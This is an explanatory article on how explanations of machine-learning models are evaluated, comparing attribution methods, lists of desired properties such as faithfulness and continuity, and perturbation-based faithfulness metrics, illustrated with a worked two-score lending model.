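# What makes an explanation of an AI model good: continuity, faithfulness, agreement with ground truth, and the metrics that test them

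## What an explanation of a model is and how it can be tested

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a sentence, and returns an output. Modern models often contain millions of fitted numbers, and reading them does not reveal why a particular loan application was refused. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain such outputs. In this field, an explanation is information about why a model produced an output, and an explanation method is the procedure that generates it. Researchers have published many explanation methods but have been slower to work out how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

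Most of the mathematics needs only a simple description of the model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats it as a function f that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a single number. For a lender's model, the features might be income, debts and years at an address. If a model sorts inputs into classes, f is the score of one class. An image classifier, for example, computes a score for "wolf", another for "husky" and so on, and picks the class with the highest score.

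### The main forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each feature a number that measures its importance to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache get weights in favour of the prediction, and the absence of fatigue gets a weight against it. For an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and the numbers usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.

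A rationale is the part of the input that mattered, marked without numerical scores. In a film review, it might be the two phrases that support the label "positive". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language-processing models, collects seven datasets in which people marked such snippets.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, so it does not need to describe the model's internals. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender who refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the output, but they add that several counterfactuals may help a person more than one, since the smallest change may be to something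 the person cannot alter.

A surrogate is a second model that imitates the model being explained and is simple enough to read. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) argues that a complex model, unlike a simple one, cannot serve as its own explanation, so a simpler approximation is needed to explain it. The surrogate may imitate the model everywhere or only near one input.

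Finally, an explanation can be a natural-language account of the reasons for the output, sometimes written by the model itself. People disagree about whether such an account must reflect what the model did. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly) reports on a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. In a talk included in the report, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defines an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, and accepts that the argument need not reflect what the model did. Elsewhere in the report, the participants want explanations, including written chains of thought, to reflect the model's actual decision-making.

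### How attribution methods arrive at their numbers

One common method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies this method by starting with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

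A feature's gradient can be zero even when the model's output depends on that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole output. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline represents the absence of the features, and for images it is often a black picture.

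*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that the gradient of an image network can change sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. Its method averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Using more than about 50 copies made little further difference.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a local surrogate. It blanks out random parts of the input (words of a text, patches of an image), records the model's output on each altered copy, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

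Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. One starts from the baseline, puts in the features' real values one at a time in random order, and notes how far each moves the output on its arrival. A feature's Shapley value is the average of those movements over all possible orders. As a formula, with n features in all:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

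The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Methods define that output differently. Sundararajan and Najmi's Baseline Shapley sets absent features to their baseline values, while Lundberg and Lee's SHAP uses the model's expected output given the features that are present. The two can give very different results. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. Baseline Shapley gave those seven no credit, but the expectation version, computed from the training data, gave them some.

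### Why explanations need testing

Two explanation methods run on the same model and input often give different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named and measured this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. The data scientists said that explanations disagreed when their top features differed, when those features were in a different order, or when they had opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all (24 of 25) thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

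Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, a Shapley method called KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One of the models was a neural network that predicted risk ratings for criminal defendants from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs had fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked on patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked on single pixels, had one of 0.001.

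On the defendants' data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed. This is probably because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, whereas gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients measure how much each feature contributes to the output. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know.

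When explanation methods conflict, one response is to train the model itself so that they agree more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is true, since two methods can share a flaw. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually has no answer, because each method defines "importance" in its own way through choices such as the baseline. That seems right, but someone who has settled on a definition still needs to know whether the attributions fit it.

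Inspecting an explanation doesn't show whether it is correct either. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", and the heatmap highlights the snow. The model may rely on the snow, in which case the explanation is right and the model is bad. Or the model may rely on the animal, and the explanation method has highlighted the wrong area. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a sensible-looking heatmap is just as ambiguous, because a faulty method can make a faulty model look sound.

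Ribeiro and colleagues tested almost exactly this case. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations led the students to the right conclusion, but the experimenters knew it was right only because they had planted the flaw. A broken explanation method that highlighted snow for a sound model would presumably have reduced trust in that model just as much, and for most real models nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

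Sundararajan, Taly and Yan met the same obstacle when they tried to evaluate attributions by experiment. They could not think of a test that would separate the model's errors from the attribution method's errors, or either of these from the side effects of altering the data. They instead stated properties that any good method must have, and other researchers have since drawn up many such lists.

### Tests with people and automatic tests

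*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how far they involve real people and real tasks. In the most demanding kind, experts use the explanation in their own work. For example, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenters measure whether they catch more errors. A less expensive kind gives lay people a simplified task. For example, they see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output or say what change to the input would alter it. The least expensive kind to run involves no people. A computer calculates a formal quantity, such as how few features the explanation uses, as a proxy for the explanation's quality.

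Only tests with people can show directly that an explanation helps anyone, but they are slow, expensive and poorly suited to showing whether the explanation is true of the model. DeYoung and colleagues warn that a rationale can be plausible, meaning that people find it agreeable, even when the model never relied on it. For this reason, Dembinsky and colleagues, who call human evaluation the gold standard for usefulness, want a separate check of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. The Dagstuhl participants put that check first because they see little sense in a user study of an explanation that is technically wrong.

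Automatic tests have the opposite weakness, since they are useful only if the computed quantity tracks what it stands for. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated that quantity. Researchers have generally not waited for this validation. Simone Stumpf, one of the Dagstuhl organisers, complains that many studies never test their explanations on people. What follows is mainly about automatic tests and how much a good score on one is worth.

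### The two-score model

A very small model shows how two methods can part company even when nothing about the model is hidden. A lender holds three numbers on each applicant, all between 0 and 1. Two of them, x1 and x2, are credit scores from different agencies. The third, x3, is a figure that the lender collects and never uses. The lender's rating is the better of the two scores:

f(x1, x2, x3) = max(x1, x2)

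Applicant A has the values (0.51, 0.49, 0.80) and so gets a rating of 0.51. Applicant B has the first two values swapped, (0.49, 0.51, 0.80), and gets the same rating.

At A, a small increase in x1 raises the rating by the same amount. A small change in x2 has no effect, because x2 is the lower score, and x3 never affects the rating. The gradient attribution at A is therefore (1, 0, 0).

The Shapley attribution uses a baseline of 0 for every feature. The three features can be added in six orders, but x3 never changes the rating, so only the order of x1 and x2 matters. Each comes before the other in three of the six orders.

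| Order of arrival | x1 adds | x2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| x1 before x2 | 0.51 − 0 = 0.51 | 0.51 − 0.51 = 0 |
| x2 before x1 | 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 | 0.49 − 0 = 0.49 |
| Average | 0.265 | 0.245 |

The Shapley attribution is (0.265, 0.245, 0), which sums to the rating of 0.51. The gradient and Shapley methods both give x1 the largest attribution and x3 zero, but they disagree on x2. The gradient method gives x2 zero, the same as x3, which the lender ignores, while the Shapley method gives it almost as much as x1, the score that set the rating.

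Each view has something in its favor. Near A, x1 is the only number that affects the rating, and an applicant who worked to raise x2 from 0.49 to 0.50 would gain nothing. But x2 is a close substitute for x1, since removing x1 lowers the rating only to 0.49. People seem to find the second way of thinking natural. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them got on a quiz. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, the group earned $5, and the participants had to divide the credit among the men. Their most common answer was much closer to the Shapley division, which is $3, $2 and nothing, than to that of a rival method. This is evidence about what people expect, but a lender's formula need not match those expectations.

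The Shapley values also depend on the baseline. If A is compared with an applicant who has 0.50 on both scores instead of 0, the same calculation gives (0.01, 0, 0), with all the credit on x1, as in the gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan considered a similar model that returns the lower of two numbers instead of the higher. For that model, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to one feature, while Shapley values split it equally. They wrote that preferring either result seemed "somewhat subjective". So far, it is just as unclear whether (1, 0, 0) or (0.265, 0.245, 0) better explains A's rating.

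## The lists of desired properties

The better explanation of A's rating, (1, 0, 0) or (0.265, 0.245, 0), depends on what one wants from an explanation. The gradient's answer is shorter, while the Shapley answer changes less when A's scores change slightly. Researchers have tried to settle such questions by listing the properties, or desiderata, that a good explanation should have before choosing how to measure them. The lists overlap a lot, but the same word often means different things in different lists.

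### Five lists

In 2018 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec proposed a list of properties that several later surveys adopted. Christoph Molnar summarises it in the book chapter *Properties of Explanations*. Four describe the explanation method, such as how much computation it needs and the range of models it can handle. Nine describe the individual explanation, such as how closely it approximates the model's predictions and how well people understand it. Molnar warns that it is unclear how to measure some of them.

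In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues drew twelve properties from earlier writing on explanation quality and used them to sort the tests in 361 conference papers. They call the list Co-12 because every name begins with "Co". Six properties concern an explanation's content (correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity), three concern its presentation (compactness, composition and confidence), and three concern its user (context, coherence and controllability). Researchers still use the list, and *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers, takes its metrics largely from it.

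Quantus, a software toolkit that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, sorts its metrics into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the formulas that researchers use to score explanations and found that almost all of them fell into four groups: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. Dembinsky and colleagues compared many earlier lists and derived seven properties. Five are technical, and the other two, parsimony and plausibility, concern how easily people can understand the explanation.

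The table shows how the terms in the five vocabularies correspond. It mostly follows the comparison by Dembinsky and colleagues, which does not include the list by Subhash and colleagues.

| Dembinsky and colleagues | Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | Nauta and colleagues | Quantus | Subhash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Fidelity | Correctness, completeness | Faithfulness, randomisation | Fidelity |
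| Plausibility | – | Coherence, contrastivity | Localisation | – |
| Continuity | Stability | Continuity | Robustness | Robustness |
| Consistency | Part of stability | Consistency | – | – |
| Parsimony | Comprehensibility, degree of importance | Compactness, covariate complexity | Complexity | Compactness |
| Coverage | Representativeness | – | – | – |
| Efficiency | Algorithmic complexity, portability, translucency | – | – | – |
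| No equivalent | Accuracy, certainty, novelty, expressive power, consistency | Composition, confidence, context, controllability | Axiomatic | Homogeneity |

"Complexity" in Quantus means the size of the explanation, while "algorithmic complexity" means how much computation it takes to produce. The idea that similar inputs should get similar explanations is called continuity, stability, robustness or sensitivity, and Subhash and colleagues note that one paper might even call it fidelity.

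Papers use "fidelity" for two different properties. *Properties of Explanations* uses it for how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues and Subhash and colleagues use it for how well an explanation captures the model's decision process. An explanation can do one without the other. The lender rates each applicant by comparing two scores and taking the higher one. A surrogate that computed (x1 + x2 + |x1 − x2|) / 2 would match every rating, but it would do so by averaging the scores and adding half the gap between them. Nauta and colleagues use "output-completeness" for agreement with the model's outputs and "reasoning-completeness" for a full description of its internal workings. They found that researchers often assess reasoning-completeness only qualitatively, so a numerical fidelity score usually measures agreement with outputs.

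### The seven properties by example

Faithfulness, which Dembinsky and colleagues call fidelity, means that an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. The lender's formula never uses x3, so any attribution that gives x3 credit for A's rating is unfaithful.

An explanation is plausible if it fits what people expect. Suppose x3 is the applicant's income. Most people would expect a lender to consider income, so an attribution that gave x3 a third of the credit for the model's output would be plausible, though false.

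Continuity requires that similar inputs get similar explanations. Applicants A and B differ by only 0.02 on each score and have the same rating. From A to B, the Shapley attribution moves from (0.265, 0.245, 0) to (0.245, 0.265, 0), while the gradient jumps from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). Subhash and colleagues explain that continuity matters because people tend to assume that an explanation of one case also holds for similar cases. If B heard that A's rating depended on the first score, B might work on that score and gain nothing. Dembinsky and colleagues also count resistance to deliberate manipulation as part of continuity, although the Compare-xAI benchmark lists it separately as "fragility".

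A method is consistent if repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation. Because LIME alters the input at random, two runs on A can produce different weights. The gradient and the exact Shapley calculation give the same numbers every time.

Parsimony means that an explanation is short and simple. The gradient credits one score and the Shapley attribution credits two, so the gradient is more parsimonious. For an image, a single concept such as "snow" is more parsimonious than thousands of pixel values.

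Coverage means that every case has an explanation. The rule "if the first score is higher, the rating equals the first score" explains A's rating but not B's.

Efficiency covers both how much computation an explanation takes and the range of models a method can handle. An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the features, and Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, points out that the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Three features have 8 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. The gradient takes much less computation, but it works only for models whose output changes smoothly enough to have one, which rules out decision trees.

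### Faithfulness and plausibility

People most often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. Like DeYoung and colleagues, Nauta and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may be wrong about the model, citing Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Conversely, a faithful explanation looks wrong when the model has learned nonsense from flawed data, as the wolf classifier did.

This matters more because researchers did not routinely measure both properties, according to a review by Nauta and colleagues. Of the 312 papers in the review that introduced an explanation method, a third offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few example explanations that look reasonable. Another 73 measured exactly one of the twelve properties, often coherence, the review's name for plausibility. The papers date from 2014 to 2020, and practice improved over that period. Still, much of the published support for these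 methods showed that their explanations looked right, which is poor evidence that they were true.

Tests with people can have the same bias. Ancona and colleagues, cited by Nauta and colleagues, warn that such tests favour simple explanations close to what the user expected, and may penalise methods that reflect the model better.

Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility because it helps people accept and interpret an explanation. This is a benefit only if the explanation is also faithful. Suppose a lender's model used applicants' ethnicity. An attribution that left this out might well look more plausible than a faithful one, and it would do more harm because fewer people would question it. Gilpin and colleagues, cited by Nauta and colleagues, consider it unethical to optimise explanations to hide undesirable attributes.

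### Correctness and completeness

Nauta and colleagues split faithfulness into correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). A rationale that names only x1 as the feature behind A's rating is correct but arguably incomplete, since it omits x1's close substitute, x2. Naming all three features would make the rationale complete but incorrect, because x3 played no part in the rating.

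Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness because an explanation that lacks either one misrepresents the model, and because the two are hard to measure separately. The tests that Nauta and colleagues collected support the second reason, since the tests for the two properties are nearly the same experiment. To test correctness, researchers remove features in the explanation's order of importance and observe how the output changes. To test completeness, they remove all the features that the explanation marks as relevant and check whether the model's decision changes.

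Even so, the distinction seems worth keeping, because different users can tolerate different faults. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a list of changes that will all work, so a false entry is a serious fault. The scientist can use knowledge of the field to rule out false entries, but could miss a discovery if the list omits something. Neither can learn from a single faithfulness score which fault an explanation has.

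### Three meanings of consistency

Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" to describe how explanations compare across repeated runs on the same model and input. Nauta and colleagues add implementation invariance, under which methods that see only inputs and outputs should give identical explanations for two models that return the same output for every input. The lender's rule and the averaging formula are two such models.

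Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec use "consistency" for yet another property, the similarity of explanations between different models that were trained on the same task and make similar predictions. In *Properties of Explanations*, Molnar calls this property "somewhat tricky" because two models can reach similar predictions from different features. For example, a second lender who averaged the two scores would rate A at 0.50, close to the first lender's 0.51. But the second lender would weight both scores equally, unlike the first, and a good explanation should show that difference. Dembinsky and colleagues leave this meaning out for the same reason, which seems right.

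Some researchers do not separate consistency from continuity. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, 2026) treats both words as synonyms for robustness. Molnar also combines the two ideas under stability, attributing instability either to a method's sensitivity to small changes in the input or to random sampling inside the method. These causes need different remedies. Running LIME many times on A alone shows how much its weights vary by chance, and a difference between the weights for A and B is a failure of continuity only if it exceeds that variation.

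### Tests that look like properties

Three of the Quantus headings describe how a test works rather than what property it measures. Localisation metrics check whether an explanation points to the part of the input that people would expect. Randomisation metrics randomise something, such as the model's parameters, and check whether the explanation changes. Axiomatic metrics check formal conditions. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore reassign localisation metrics to plausibility, randomisation metrics to faithfulness, and each axiomatic metric to the property its condition concerns.

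Different lists can place the same test under different properties. One test involves training a second model on randomly shuffled labels and checking that its explanations differ from those of the original model. Nauta and colleagues classify it under contrastivity, the requirement that explanations of different outcomes should differ, while Dembinsky and colleagues classify it under faithfulness.

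Ground-truth agreement, the match between an explanation and an answer fixed in advance, is also better understood as a kind of test. Its meaning depends on where the answer came from. If doctors marked the area of an X-ray they would look at, agreement with their marks shows only plausibility, because the model may have used something else. If the model's formula is known, as with the lender's, agreement shows faithfulness. If researchers built a dataset around their own rule, agreement shows faithfulness only if the model learned that rule, so Nauta and colleagues advise first checking that the model's accuracy is almost perfect. Dembinsky and colleagues list tests on datasets with known answers under both plausibility and faithfulness. They found 119 sources for such tests, more than for any of their other 40 metric families, so this ambiguity affects a large part of the literature.

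The meaning of coherence has also shifted. Nauta and colleagues define it as agreement with what people already know and believe, but *EXCODER* measures it by the agreement between different explanation methods. These definitions can give different results, because two methods can agree on an explanation that no person would expect.

### Whether some properties come first

A worthless explanation can easily satisfy several properties perfectly. Dembinsky and colleagues give two examples. A heatmap that highlights the whole image is complete because it leaves out nothing that mattered, but it is not parsimonious and is unlikely to be correct. A method that names the same concept for every input is as consistent, continuous and parsimonious as possible, but it ignores everything specific to each input.

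A method that answers "the first score" for every applicant also does well on coverage and efficiency, because it has an answer for everyone and takes almost no computation. If applicants expect the first agency's score to matter most, the answer is plausible too. The method then has six of the seven properties without using the model at all. It fails only on faithfulness, because B's rating came from the second score.

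Faithfulness alone is not enough either. A printout of every operation and fitted number in a model would describe it perfectly. That printout would be one short line for the lender's formula, but for a large neural network it would be too long to be useful to a reader.

Most lists nevertheless treat their properties as separate and equal. Nauta and colleagues advise researchers to choose tests that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible. Dembinsky and colleagues propose a rough order. They put faithfulness first, because without it an explanation can be arbitrary. Consistency and continuity come next, then parsimony and plausibility, and coverage and efficiency are a bonus. They add that the order can change with the use case.

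The constant answer is a good argument for putting faithfulness first, but probably as a minimum that an explanation must meet before its other qualities count. It does not show that more faithfulness is always better. An applicant may be better off with a short explanation that omits a minor feature than with a complete one that is too long to use.

Zhang and colleagues object to flat lists for a different reason. Their own vocabulary has about fifty entries, from faithfulness to legal compliance, but they argue that broad goals such as trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness. They propose drawing a graph for each purpose, with an arrow from one property to another if the first must hold before anyone can meaningfully pursue the second. They then mark which properties researchers can already define, compute and measure, to find the gaps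 in each graph. In their example of a person overseeing an AI system, faithfulness and robustness pass this check, but "effectiveness" and "understandability" still lack precise definitions.

An explanation can increase people's trust in a model without being faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research showing that people trust predictions more readily when an explanation comes with them, often without examining the explanation carefully. But Zhang and colleagues define the goal as appropriate trust, which does depend on faithfulness because a false explanation gives no good reason to trust a model.

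Other arrows are harder to accept. In the oversight example, the robustness of the AI system ultimately depends on the robustness of its explanations. Taken literally, this seems wrong, because the lender's formula would behave the same way if nobody explained it. The arrow makes more sense as a claim about what the overseer can know. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own judgement to draw the graphs, that other experts could draw them differently, and that nobody has yet tested them on a large scale.

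### What the lists leave out

Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec include accuracy, meaning how well an explanation predicts new data. This makes sense for a surrogate that will replace the model. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude it because it compares the explanation with the world, whereas faithfulness compares it with the model. The model's own accuracy is a separate matter. Robnik-Šikonja states that the correctness of an explanation is independent of the correctness of the prediction, but also reports that more accurate models gave better explanations in experiments. The two statements are compatible if "better" means closer to the real relationships in the data, since a faithful explanation reproduces the model's errors.

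Dembinsky and colleagues leave out several other properties because they describe something other than the explanation's quality. Novelty, for example, is whether an input is unlike the training data. Expressive power and composition concern an explanation's format, such as rules or a picture. A statement of the model's confidence is extra information, which they would treat as a separate explanation.

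They also restrict their list to properties that a computer could measure, at least in principle. This excludes "context" (how relevant an explanation is to a particular user's needs) and leaves only stand-ins for how well people understand the explanation. Molnar calls that understanding "the elephant in the room" because it is very hard to define and measure but extremely important. Subhash and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They define compactness as the mental effort an explanation takes, then find that all the formulas for it measure some form of size.

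The lists disagree more sharply about fairness. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude it because it is a property of the model, and an explanation that reveals a lender's bias should not be marked down for that bias. Subhash and colleagues keep fairness, safety and privacy in scope, arguing that they are crucial to explanation quality. Their homogeneity property concerns whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, which Dembinsky and colleagues' reason for excluding fairness does not cover. If a lender's explanations were faithful for men and much less so for women, the explanations would be at fault even if the ratings were perfectly fair. None of the seven properties would show this directly, but scoring each one separately for men and women would.

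## Faithfulness tests that change the input

If an explanation is faithful, changing the features it marks as important should change the model's output, and changing the rest should have little effect. In many tests based on this idea, the tester alters some features of an input, runs the same model again, and compares the change in its score with what the explanation implies. The tests differ in which features the tester alters, by how much, and what counts as a match, and these differences are enough to reverse the result for A's rating.

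### Removing features in order of importance

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, tested heatmaps by destroying an image piece by piece. They divided the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their heatmap scores. Starting from the top, they replaced each square with random pixel values and recorded the score of the predicted class after every step. If the heatmap has found what the model relies on, the score should fall quickly. The "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC, is the average fall over L steps:

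AOPC = [ 1 / (L + 1) ] × Σ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ], summed from k = 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. A higher AOPC is better. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of each image, and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three collections. The best heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels.

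In the two-score model, removing a feature means setting it to the baseline of 0. The Shapley attribution (0.265, 0.245, 0) ranks the features x1, x2, x3, and removing them in that order takes A's rating from 0.51 to 0.49, then 0, then 0. The falls from 0.51 are 0, 0.02, 0.51 and 0.51, so the AOPC is 1.04 / 4 = 0.26. The gradient attribution (1, 0, 0) also ranks x1 first, but x2 and x3 tie. Removing x2 next also gives an AOPC of 0.26, but removing x3 next gives falls of 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.51, and an AOPC of 0.14.

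Petsiuk, Das and Saenko used two similar curves in *RISE* (2018). For the deletion curve, they removed the most important pixels first and measured the area under the class probability curve, where smaller is better. For the insertion curve, they added the most important pixels first, and a larger area is better because the probability should rise early. At A, insertion does not distinguish between the two attributions, because both add x1 first, and x1 alone restores the full rating of 0.51.

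Deletion and insertion curves also favor different heatmaps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion, because the score drops sooner when the first few regions are decisive. Spread-out maps do better on insertion, because they add more secondary information to the blank image early on. The paper prefers deletion because its altered images start close to the original, while insertion starts from an arbitrary black image. However, deletion images are close to the original only in the first steps, and a full deletion curve also ends at a blank image. The preference also favors the paper's own explanation method, which does best on deletion, while the method from *RISE* does best on insertion.

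### Keeping or removing a rationale

A rationale has no ranking, so the tester removes all of it or keeps nothing else. DeYoung and colleagues defined one score for each operation. With m(x) as the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, and r as the rationale:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the model loses confidence without the rationale. For sufficiency, low is good, because the model needs nothing else. The lender's rating can stand in for the probability, which gives these scores at A:

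| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 | 0.51 − 0.51 = 0 |
| x2 | 0.51 − 0.51 = 0 | 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 |
| x3 | 0.51 − 0.51 = 0 | 0.51 − 0 = 0.51 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.51 − 0 = 0.51 | 0.51 − 0.51 = 0 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 0.51 − 0 = 0.51 | 0.51 − 0.51 = 0 |

The rationale "x1" has perfect sufficiency, because the first score alone is enough to produce the rating, but almost no comprehensiveness, because removing that score barely changes the rating.

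In the last row, adding x3 to the rationale does not worsen the score on either test, so neither test detects a false entry, a fault that Subhash and colleagues consider serious for a loan applicant. Limiting the length of the rationale helps. When an explanation method scored every word, DeYoung and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring words, as many as people had marked on average in that dataset. They also tried the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results.

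DeYoung and colleagues compared these averages with those from random rankings. On e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, removing LIME's top words lowered the probability by 0.437 on average, against 0.081 for random words. On a dataset of long articles about clinical trials, the average drop was only 0.006 for LIME and 0.046 for the gradient, the best method there, against −0.001 for random words. The model used on the articles was also poor at its task. DeYoung and colleagues offered their metrics as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

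### Comparing attributions with the size of the change

An attribution contains more than a ranking. If it gives x1 a weight of 1, one can read it as a prediction of how far the output will move when x1 changes, and check the prediction. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call the average squared error of such predictions the infidelity:

infidelity = average over I of ( I · φ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

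I is the change that the tester subtracts from the input, and φ is the attribution. I · φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. Lower infidelity is better.

This formula treats an attribution as a rate per unit of input. The gradient is already a rate, but Shapley values are amounts, so one first divides each by the feature's distance from the baseline. At A that gives (0.265 / 0.51, 0.245 / 0.49, 0), or about (0.52, 0.50, 0). When the tester removes one score at a time, multiplying by the full value of the feature brings the original Shapley amounts back:

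| Removed | Actual fall | Gradient predicts | Squared error | Shapley predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.49² = 0.240 | 0.265 | 0.245² = 0.060 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245² = 0.060 |
| Mean | | | 0.120 | | 0.060 |

Including x3, which both attributions get exactly right, lowers the mean infidelity to 0.08 for the gradient and 0.04 for the Shapley attribution, which is still the lower of the two.

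Now suppose the tester lowers each score by only 0.01. Lowering x1 takes the rating from 0.51 to 0.50, and lowering x2 has no effect. The gradient predicts both results exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley rates predict falls of about 0.0052 and 0.005 where the true falls are 0.01 and 0, so their infidelity is about 0.000024. That number is tiny only because the changes are tiny, since each prediction is off by about half the size of the change.

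The gradient has the lower infidelity for reductions below about 0.04, which is twice the gap between A's two scores. For larger reductions, the Shapley attribution has the lower infidelity, even though the model and both explanations are the same.

Yeh and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. If the tester changes one feature at a time by ever smaller amounts, the attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient. If the tester removes random sets of features, suitably weighted, the best attribution is the Shapley value. If the tester removes features one at a time, the best is occlusion, which credits each feature with the fall in the rating that its removal causes. At A, occlusion gives (0.02, 0, 0) and an infidelity of 0, but it leaves 0.49 of the rating unexplained. The kind of change therefore largely determines which method scores best.

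A related metric looks only at whether the predictions and the changes rise and fall together. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation over sets S of a fixed size:

faithfulness = corr over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S set to the baseline) )

Removing one feature at a time at A lowers the model's output by 0.02, 0 and 0. The gradient (1, 0, 0) is proportional to these falls, so its correlation with them is 1, while the Shapley attribution's is 0.56. Infidelity ranked the two attributions in the opposite order for the same three removals. The gradient is right that only x1 matters but badly wrong about how much, and correlation ignores that error because it doesn't depend on scale.

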